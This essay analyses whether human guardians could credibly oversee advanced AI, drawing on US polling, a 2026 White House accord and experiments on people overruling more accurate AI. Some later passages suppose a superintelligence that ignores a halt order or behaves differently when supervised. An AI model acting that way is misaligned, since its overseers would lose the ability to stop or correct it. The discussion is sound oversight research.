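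The principles can conflict. Rotation could remove auditors just as they have learned to examine a very complicated system. Laux expects every applicable principle to improve overseers' incentives, but he is less certain that the principles would make overseers more competent.

His argument is theoretical, and he applies it mainly to public institutions. Visible checks might reassure people who suspect that guardians are lazy or corrupt, but worry people who had assumed that guardians were reliable enough not to need checking.

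### A person, a board, a profession or a company

One named person is the easiest overseer to recognise and question, and cannot pass the blame to colleagues. But one person can die, take a bribe or make a bad decision, and could pay only a tiny part of the cost of a disaster.

A board continues if a member dies, and may make fewer mistakes than one person. If one person would approve 10% of dangerous plans, three such people would approve 2.8% by majority vote, or 0.1% if any member could block a plan. These figures assume that the members make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all rely on the same AI system's explanation of its plan. A board also makes it harder to say who is at fault, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls "the problem of many hands". Recording each member's vote would help.

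A licensed profession can suspend a careless member's right to practise before the carelessness causes harm. Its members would also be the kind of well-informed audience that Lerner and Tetlock found useful. Gill, Lerner and Meosky argue that American schools have used professional accountability too little compared with accountability based on test results, rules or markets, though they expect schools to need a combination. But members of a profession may protect one another, and no profession has experience of controlling a superintelligence.

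An insured company outlives its employees and can pay larger claims than they can. Its insurer also has a financial reason to inspect the system and charge more if it looks dangerous. But a $1 billion policy would cover only 0.1% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, and the insurer would have little reason to care how far the damage exceeded the policy's limit. The public might also have no individual to hold responsible.

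Hospitals combine several of these arrangements. An injured patient can often identify the doctor responsible, complain to the body that licenses doctors, and claim money from an insurer. A guardian could be held to account in similar ways, although when the risk is a catastrophe, the power to suspend a licence early would matter far more than insurance.

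## Whom would the public trust to oversee advanced AI?

Most Americans want someone to keep AI under human control, but no possible overseer had the trust of half the public in the largest survey to compare them. Independent experts came closest, at 43%, and the companies that build AI came last. But independent experts cannot stop an AI system unless someone gives them the power, and few people trust the governments that could give them that power.

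### The demand for human control

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. According to Fortune, only about half thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

Support for safeguards is even higher when pollsters don't specify who would provide them. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most people probably wouldn't see slower development as a drawback, since 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter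 fears* (2026) reports that when Quinnipiac asked voters in another question to make a harder choice, between safety and winning the race to dominate AI, nearly eight in ten still preferred safety.

None of this shows that people would feel calmer if they got what they asked for. Some of them aren't afraid to begin with. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% wanted guardrails and 25% had little or no concern about human survival, so at least 16% must have been in both groups.

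A survey from early 2026 also found demand for regulation among optimists. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Pessimism evidently increases demand for regulation, but it cannot be the only cause.

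Other people may be too uncomfortable with AI for human control to satisfy them. Rutgers University asked about using AI in hiring, loans, college admissions, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, but between 45% and 54% did not want AI used in those decisions at all. Only 34% would let it assist with hiring while a human made the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole.

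People may also want control for themselves, which an outside overseer would not give them. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), an essay by an opinion researcher, argues that people want to stay "in the driver's seat" of their own lives and work. In one of the surveys it describes, 86% of business owners and executives agreed that full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority. Their agreement does not imply that they want the federal government to control it for them.

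### Companies, governments and experts

Anthropic (2026) published the largest comparison of possible overseers. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company which institutions they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

| Possible overseer | Share who trust it to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
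| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic is an AI company, so it had little reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of AI companies. It does have an interest in the top result, because it has proposed mandatory independent testing of advanced AI. But other pollsters found much the same. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people most trust independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI.

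Quinnipiac's figures for AI companies look a little better. In its poll, 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the companies' leaders, and 74% had little or none. Only 3% had a lot, though, and 45% had none. The two surveys are compatible, because someone with "some" trust in a chief executive might believe what he says about his products but not want him to decide the future of AI. Anthropic's survey also came before the incidents of summer 2026, so trust in the companies may have fallen since.

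Most people would give AI companies some role in oversight. In September, CBS News found that people wanted companies and the government to share the job of managing AI, and did not expect the companies to do it responsibly by themselves. Fox News found voters divided over who should be in charge of AI's development. Men and voters aged 65 or over preferred Congress, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor its own systems. Only 11% wanted the president to regulate AI. People may choose the industry because they think only engineers understand the systems, even if they have doubts about the companies.

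These questions were about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute asked people who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, after describing such a system, including its ability to outmanoeuvre human organisations. The three most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth, but they were the first choice of the people who knew least about what AI can already do, who made up about 15% of the sample.

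International bodies did much worse in Anthropic's survey than international scientific organisations did in the institute's. The word "scientific" may explain the difference, because "international body" may make people think of diplomats arguing at the United Nations, whereas "international scientific organisation" sounds more like a group of independent experts. The surveys also asked different questions, one about trust and the other about who ought to decide, and a person can think an organisation ought to decide without trusting it much.

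In the institute's poll, one in five people said they trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. This answer was most common among people who wanted developers to stop building expert-level AI, or at least to wait until they could show it was safe. The people with the strongest reservations about advanced AI would therefore be among the hardest to reassure by choosing the right overseer.

The 43% for independent experts may also overstate trust in any actual expert. Each respondent can imagine whichever experts they like, but a real guardian's employers, politics or past mistakes would give some people a reason to doubt her independence or competence.

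### Wanting action from a government that few people trust

In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. At least 51% therefore wanted the government involved without trusting the federal government to decide.

Other surveys found the same combination of support for regulation and doubt about the government. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AP-NORC poll also found strong support for government action, but 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes a poll in which people lacked confidence in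 the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and cites a 2024 survey in which 58% said the government had not gone far enough.

These answers are consistent. A person who doubts that the police will catch a burglar can still call them, because nobody else has the power to arrest him. Similarly, a mediocre AI regulator may seem better to many people than leaving companies to regulate themselves, probably more so when even fewer people trust the companies.

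People may also want the government to do something more limited than run AI. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three things that would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 29% chose independent watchdogs "with real power". A government could pass a liability law and leave the courts to apply it, so people who want such a law need not trust officials to judge whether a particular AI system is safe.

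However, someone might support government oversight because company oversight would be worse, yet remain just as afraid. Support for government action is therefore much weaker evidence of whether people feel reassured than the share who trust the federal government (20%).

In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) also reported, in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, strong support in both parties for a new federal AI agency and for a government-designed test to keep developers accountable. People might give a new agency a chance because it would have no track record, but they might equally assume that it would be like the rest of the government.

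### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The measures are meant in part to give the public greater confidence that advanced AI operates safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes his post and much of the accord.

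Each company promised four layers of checks. It would monitor its models during training and use, and ensure they did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team would make sure this monitoring worked. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the monitoring. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixed any problems.

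*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although it mentions that lawmakers might later turn its measures into laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would be on it or how it would work. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting without signing.

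In practice, each company's board would have to enforce the accord against its own management. A determined board could dismiss a chief executive who ignored an auditor's warning. But directors generally answer to shareholders, who might lose a lot of money if the company withdrew a profitable model. If a company promised an audit and never held one, a consumer protection agency might accuse it of deceiving the public, but that would punish the company for breaking its promise without stopping a dangerous system.

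Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing. Each company can therefore apparently choose its own auditor, who may want to be rehired. The auditor assesses the company's controls, and the accord does not mention any power to halt a system.

The board committee comes closest to a guardian in the accord, because it has some authority over the company and a duty to see that problems are fixed. Its members can also be identified, at least in principle. But they would work for the institution the public trusts least, and the public could not remove them.

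### Did the accord change opinion?

No poll taken since the signing shows that the accord made people less afraid, but none was a good test of it.

The University of Georgia polled 1,000 likely Georgia voters on 7–15 October, at least a week after the signing. Nearly seven in ten thought the government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). One of them, a nurse, told the newspaper that companies asked to regulate themselves had largely done so "toward their own interest". The result suggests that a voluntary agreement did not satisfy most of these voters. But the poll covers one state, and there is no matching figure from September, so the share could have been higher before the signing.

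Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025. It dated the results 5 October, six days after the accord was signed, so they can show little about its effect. The increase also covers ten months that included the Hugging Face attack.

In a larger national poll published by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in the second half of October, 73% of people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. AI companies had just promised to prevent their models from doing this in unintended ways. Some people may not have heard of the promise or believed it. Others could have been thinking of criminals who use AI to hack, and the promise does little to stop them.

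A Czech report on the same poll, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, says that 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. AP-NORC had found the same share in a poll that ended the day before the signing. This is weak evidence that the accord didn't greatly improve people's view of the president's approach, though the pollsters used different samples, so opinion could have shifted slightly in either direction. On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, Millman (2026) reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines.

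None of these results comes from a question about the accord. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC both finished interviewing within two days of the signing, so either could have made a useful comparison by repeating its questions in October and also asking whether people had heard of the accord.

### Who should employ the guardian?

A guardian who works for the AI company would start with the least public trust. The company could fund the guardian without employing them, for instance through a compulsory fee that every developer pays to a separate body. The size of the fee should not depend on what the guardian decides.

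An overseer would need the power to stop the system as well as independence. People may trust a professor who publishes alarming reports about an AI system, but the company can ignore her. The accord's outside auditor has no legal power to shut a system down, whereas the local board that appealed to people in the nuclear plant survey could shut down the plant.

Only a government can give an outsider the legal authority to shut down a company's system. But if the president or a minister appoints the guardian, people who distrust that politician could distrust the guardian too. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving the guardian a fixed term, requiring approval from both parties, and letting only a court dismiss her. These protections would let her use the government's authority without depending on its goodwill, but they would reassure only people who knew about them.

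A board with several kinds of members could give more people at least one member to trust, but they may not trust the board as a whole. In Anthropic's survey, between 43% and 63% of people trusted at least one of two groups, independent experts and the federal government, depending on how many trusted both. Someone who trusts scientists and distrusts officials might worry that the officials would outvote the scientists. Letting any single member halt the system would deal with that worry, but it would also cause more needless shutdowns.

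As noted earlier, even a popular overseer may mostly reassure the people who are least afraid and do little for the most worried. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that the 6% of Americans who use AI every day for both work and personal life trusted every institution more than average and worried less about every harm.

### One guardian for everyone

Republicans and Democrats agree to a surprising extent about rules for AI. In the Rutgers survey, 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation. The difference was larger among Georgia's voters, but 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats there wanted the government to do more.

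The parties agree much less about who should be in charge. In its early 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey. A little-known scientist would presumably divide people far less than two presidential candidates, but might divide them more after a president had chosen and praised her.

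The party with more confidence in AI can also change. Rutgers found that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence hardly changed. Trump replaced a Democratic president between the two surveys, so people may have more confidence in AI when their own party is in power, though other events could also explain the change. If the presidency is the reason, a guardian closely associated with one administration could lose many of her supporters at the next election without doing anything differently.

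All of these figures come from the United States, and an overseer whom Americans trust might not reassure people elsewhere. In the earlier data on Japan and the United Kingdom, only about a quarter of people had high trust in their own national government. They would have less reason to trust an American official, who owes them no duty and whom they cannot vote out. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a Deloitte survey in which 66% of business and IT leaders were at least moderately concerned about relying on foreign-controlled AI infrastructure.

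An international overseer would be the obvious alternative for a system that could affect every country. The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that many Americans might accept a scientific body, but respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted international bodies no more than the federal government. Each country could instead appoint an inspector to a shared body, so that people could listen to someone from their own country. The inspectors might then disagree in public, and people would have to decide which of them to believe.

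## Would a human guardian reassure if the system outperformed the guardian?

People usually give a job to an AI system because it does the job better than they do. Its guardian must then correct a system that usually has better judgement. In most experiments on this problem, people catch some of the AI's errors but overrule it too often when it is right, and on average they would do better to leave it alone. A guardian who only has to stop the system has an easier task. It is unclear whether the public recognises any of this.

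Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation". One irony is that asking people to oversee automated systems gives them "an impossible task". Green adds that it is harder to judge whether an algorithm's prediction is good than to make a prediction yourself.

### When should an overseer overrule the system?

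Writing in In-Mind, Langer, Baum and Laux ask readers to suppose that a medical AI is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%. If each case has two possible answers, and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, then 100 cases divide up like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those. If the doctor overrules the AI at every disagreement, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, which is the doctor's own accuracy. Deciding each disagreement by coin toss gives 85% on average. If the doctor never overrules the AI, accuracy stays at 90%, but the doctor has no effect on it. A doctor who always knew when to overrule the AI would raise accuracy to 98%.

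The doctor therefore helps only by knowing when to overrule the AI. Researchers call this skill appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. In this example, overruling the AI would do harm in 18 cases and good in 8, so to improve on the AI, the doctor must be more than 2.25 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI were right in 99% of cases, the doctor would have to be about 25 times as likely.

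### How well people catch AI errors

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to this example in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. An AI gave advice on each car, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time.

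Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of trials, and it had been right in about two-thirds of those. Overall, the AI's advice was right three times out of four, while participants' final answers were right about 64% of the time, so they would have done better to accept the advice every time. They had some ability to spot errors, since they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But because most of the advice was right, they needed to be more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice for overruling to improve their accuracy, and they were only 1.4 times as likely.

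Giving people more information made them follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Some participants saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, along with written explanations. They accepted 77% of the correct advice, compared with 68% among people who saw only the overall verdict, but they also rejected less of the wrong advice (35% compared with 44%). People were more likely to follow the AI when the two separate verdicts agreed, even though the researchers made sure the advice was no more accurate in those cases.

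*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 earlier experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, and found the same kind of loss. The human made the final decision in nearly all of the human-AI systems. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The pair fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI when the AI was better than the human, but beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better.

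One study in the review shows the contrast with an AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the guardian of a superintelligence would be very poorly placed to judge when to overrule it.

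That explanation is uncertain, however. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that teams that answered well were not reliably good at using the AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice, and some weak teams accepted bad advice.

The loss persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks.

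A hospital could truthfully announce that its doctors make fewer mistakes with AI than without it, and patients might conclude that the doctors make the AI safer. Supporting that conclusion would require a different comparison, between doctors working with the AI and the AI working alone.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. A guardian who prevented one fatal error and introduced ten trivial ones would lower the system's accuracy but make it safer. Experiments that weight all mistakes equally cannot detect this benefit.

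Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. For example, police in London believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often made the opposite mistake, overruling algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. Training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

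Green mentions an exception, a study of a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result in the review of default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers check whether each case meets a list of requirements. The AI did better than unassisted people on every requirement, but people working with it caught most of its mistakes and did at least as well as the AI alone on most requirements. A less capable overseer can therefore improve on a more capable system, at least in work with definite requirements to check.

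Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied tasks closer to a guardian's. The questions covered scientific knowledge, long documents, factual claims and detecting deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the majority answer of several people.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 15%. People tended to fail on the same hard questions as the AI, so the doctor example is probably too optimistic.

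The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. This raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5 points when it was wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The participants were not experts, and experts might have caught more errors. But the AI, GPT-5-mini, was far from the strongest available in 2026, and a stronger one would have made fewer errors for them to catch.

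### Accountability between unequals

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a much larger gap in ability would undermine accountability. According to Rost, theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds, which nobody needed to state because it has always been true.

Rost's main example is a superintelligence with a limited role in government, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions would have the right to suspend or dissolve that role. In this example the AI governs, whereas the guardian proposal puts a human in charge of the AI. But both arrangements require people to judge the conduct of something much more capable than they are.

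Central banks show how accountability works when the gap in expertise between overseers and those they oversee is modest. A central bank publishes its reasoning, and even if that reasoning is obscure, legislators can question the bank's leaders and politicians can eventually replace them. The legislators may know less economics than the bankers, but they have economists on their staff and can see whether inflation is on target.

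Rost thinks all these checks would weaken together if the system were superintelligent, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the system has done. A guardian could publish the system's reasons, question it at hearings and withdraw some of its powers as a penalty, but these measures would not help much if the guardian could not tell a good reason from a bad one. Adding more checks of the same kind would make oversight look stronger without necessarily improving it.

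Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better research tools might solve the first problem, but not the second. Rost expects a superintelligence to pose the second, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways humans can't.

That seems too strong as a general claim. A system might outperform people mainly because it works faster and remembers more, and a person could then follow any single step of its reasoning. People still couldn't check ten million steps in practice, but a large team could check a random sample.

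A human guardian avoids part of Rost's problem, since the public can question, understand and dismiss a person. But a guardian who cannot evaluate the system can explain only their own conduct, such as which tests they ordered and whose advice they took. They could not honestly say whether the system's plan was good. They might also take the blame for a failure they had no way to recognise.

Critics could object that Rost's argument is circular, because if legitimate government requires citizens to understand the reasons for decisions, an entity whose reasons nobody understands must fail the test. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same framework, so it doesn't rule everything out. This shows that some human institutions can pass the test, but not that a superintelligence ever could. Rost also accepts that some of the failures, including those of accountability,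 may depend on the limits of current technology.

### Overseeing experts

People already oversee experts they can't match. Patients choose surgeons, and company directors with no engineering training supervise engineers. Both rely on results, qualifications and other experts' opinions. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which supports this approach. For Raz, people can have good reason to obey an authority they don't understand if obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do. But they must still be able to judge its record.

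A surgeon's record is informative because surgeons perform many similar operations and people can see which patients recover. A superintelligence might act on a whole economy at once, and nobody could be sure what would have happened without it.

A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. After 1,000 days without one, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the daily risk was below about 0.3%. A daily risk of 0.3% would mean about a two-in-three chance of a disaster within a year.

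A second opinion would be a weaker check on a superintelligence than on a surgeon. A patient who doubts one surgeon can ask another who is about as skilled, but no human would be as skilled as a superintelligence. The guardian would have to consult less capable people or other AI systems.

### Tools and teams

A guardian could work with other people. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, individuals answered 43.5% of questions correctly, while the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. This gain was useful, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap with the AI.

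Breaking a problem into smaller parts can help more. Xu and colleagues had the AI split the questions it was least confident about into smaller ones, gave people the parts it was unsure about, and combined the answers. Compared with people working unaided, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual searches, but lowered it by about 42 points on a set of very hard science questions.

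It made no difference to detecting deception, which is one of the things people would most want a guardian to notice. This may be because the AI generated the wrong smaller questions. For a conversation about gardening, for instance, it generated questions about the gardening advice rather than about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. These results come from a small number of questions, so the exact gains are uncertain.

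How well a guardian can oversee a system that outperforms them depends partly on whether they can check an answer without having to find it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can still confirm in a minute that a finished one is correct. A forecast that a prisoner will reoffend can't be checked this way, so Green's claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one is plausible in that case. A superintelligence that had to justify its plans in steps people could verify would be much easier to oversee, although many important plans may not break down into such steps.

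The guardian could also use other AI systems as checkers. If the checkers made errors independently, several would catch more mistakes than one. But AI systems often make the same mistakes, and people may trust their agreement too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, bad AI advice led the teams to abandon a correct initial answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

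### Stopping instead of correcting

Stopping a system takes less understanding than correcting it. A doctor can stop a treatment plan with only a reason to doubt it and a safe way to care for the patient in the meantime, but has to know of a better plan to correct it.

If the doctor in the earlier example halts the AI's plan at every disagreement instead of replacing it, the 26 halted plans include 8 of the AI's 10 errors. Only 2 errors go ahead, but 18 good plans are delayed. The doctor can therefore prevent most of the AI's errors by halting its plans, even though overruling it at the same disagreements made the system worse.

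This is a good reason to have a guardian even when the system is more capable than the guardian. The reason is strongest when an error would be irreversible and a delay would only be expensive.

False alarms could still make the arrangement hard to sustain. If the AI were right in 99% of cases and the doctor in 80%, the doctor would halt about 21 plans in every 100, and on average fewer than one of those plans would be wrong. A guardian who was mistaken in 24 of every 25 halts would come under pressure to stop interfering, and might stop trusting their own doubts. If people and AI tend to fail on the same problems, the guardian would also miss more of the AI's errors.

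Watching a system as it works has a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that someone who monitors a system and intervenes in exceptional cases needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one. A superintelligence's actions might often be both unusual and good.

Some systems are also dangerous to stop. Halting a research program may only delay the research, but halting the software that runs a power grid could cut off electricity to hospitals. The guardian's ability to stop such a system would be more useful if engineers had prepared a safe way to carry on without the system.

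Stopping the system need not depend on the guardian's judgement if its mandate has a time limit. Rost describes the Roman dictators, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency with full authority for at most six months. Such a limit lets a mandate end without anyone having to prove that its holder has done wrong. But Rost warns that emergency powers tend to expand when the social pressures that uphold their limits weaken.

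A guardian's power to stop the system also works only if the system obeys. Rost considers several reasons why a superintelligence might accept limits it could overcome. For example, it might share its overseers' belief in those limits, or conclude that keeping human trust was worthwhile. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either. A guardian's limited understanding may be manageable if the system reliably stops when told to, but even a guardian who understood the system fully would still need it to obey.

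### False reassurance

Langer, Baum and Laux compare their imaginary hospital, where doctors review an AI's treatment plans, with one where the AI works alone. Most patients would probably prefer the hospital with doctors and feel safer there, even if it made more mistakes. If the doctors tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the AI, 85% of that hospital's decisions would be right, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

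The doctors might still be useful, for instance by noticing that a patient was frightened or explaining why a treatment was necessary. But Langer, Baum and Laux say that even a purely symbolic human can make an AI feel more familiar, much as a picture of a credit card makes paying by phone feel more familiar.

Langer, Baum and Laux also argue that the EU's AI Act has the wrong priorities for oversight. One of the Act's aims is to encourage people to use AI, partly by making it trustworthy. Yet it relies on human overseers mainly to reduce risk, although the evidence that they do so is limited, and pays less attention to other benefits they could bring, such as making decisions easier to challenge. The researchers want organisations to decide what an overseer is for before designing the job, and not to treat that person as the last defence against every remaining risk.

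False reassurance could also increase danger by making people accept systems they would otherwise reject. Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use their discretion. Green argues that the court should have examined the program more closely and kept it out of sentencing if the doubts remained.

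If overseers prevented 10% of a system's errors, but their presence reassured the public enough to double its use, total errors would rise by 80%, even though each use would be slightly safer.

Neither Green nor Langer, Baum and Laux measured an effect like this. Other researchers have shown that an overseer can make people slightly more willing to accept AI, and that overseers often fail to improve its accuracy. These findings make false reassurance likely in some cases, but they come from studies of different systems and different people. A direct test would measure, in the same setting, whether the overseer improved the system's decisions and whether the people affected by them became less afraid.

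### Does the public see the problem?

The British study of visas and parking permits and the Danish survey on health care both suggest that people want a human involved without thinking much about whether that human can catch the AI's errors. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes research by Longoni and Bonezzi in which most people chose a human provider over an AI, even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. They may have understood the risk but cared more about being able to talk to someone.

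Patients may also want AI to be more accurate than doctors and still want humans to oversee it. These are hard to combine, because the more accurate the AI became, the less a doctor could do to correct it. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, a survey of prostate cancer patients, 55.5% said they would trust AI more if it proved more accurate than doctors, and 48.2% were concerned about a lack of human oversight, though these weren't necessarily the same patients.

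*Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports an experiment with 287 people that found signs of discomfort with a large gap in ability. Participants preferred AI teammates that let them contribute meaningfully and that tended to defer to them, and the results implied that the AI's abilities should be comparable to the user's. A superintelligence could defer to people, but its abilities would far exceed theirs. These findings are about preferences for teammates, though, and disliking a teammate that does all the work is very different from fearing it.

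No known experiment varies both an AI's capability and the human oversight of it, then measures fear. The nearest recent match is *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), which varied how often an AI wrongly rejected qualified applicants, whether it decided alone or with a human, and whether applicants could appeal or ask for a human from the start. But participants chose between hiring processes, so their answers show which process they preferred, not whether either frightened them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closer to measuring fear because it surveyed Americans about the risks of advanced AI, but it related their views to trust and support for regulation rather than to different kinds of oversight.

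A suitable experiment would need four groups. Two would read about an AI slightly less capable than its human experts, and two about an AI far more capable than any human. In each pair, one description would include a guardian and the other would not. Everyone would report how afraid they were and whether they thought anyone could tell when the AI was wrong.

If the public sees the problem, the guardian should reduce fear less for the more capable AI. A study testing this would have to be large. If a guardian lowered fear by 0.13 standard deviations for the weaker AI and not at all for the stronger one, researchers would need about 1,860 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

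### How far do medical and administrative results apply?

The results on catching errors are likely to point in the same direction for a superintelligence. Any system that is more accurate than its overseer will be right more often when the two disagree, and an overseer would have even more trouble with a superintelligence than with an AI that is slightly better at judging car prices. The size of the effect is much less certain, because none of these experiments involved a system far beyond every human expert, and averages from small gaps in ability may be a poor guide to enormous ones.

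The experiments also had known answers. Mishra and colleagues could count their participants' mistakes because three car experts had already judged the prices. If a superintelligence proposed a new way to run an economy, there might be no one who could check the guardian's decisions, so a bad guardian could seem competent for years.

Ordinary AI errors also differ from the behaviour people fear most. A medical AI that misreads a scan isn't trying to mislead the doctor, and its mistakes don't become harder to find when someone looks for them. A system that pursued its own aims might behave differently under supervision, so results from medical AI could make oversight look more effective than it would be with such a system.

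Studies of medical AI could also be a misleading guide to whether human oversight of a superintelligence would reassure people. Patients can meet their doctor, and most people believe that doctors know something about medicine. It would be harder to believe that anyone knew enough to check a superintelligence, so being told that "a human expert oversees the system" might comfort people less. But people might also want a human in charge much more when the danger is extinction rather than a wrong prescription. The existing experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.
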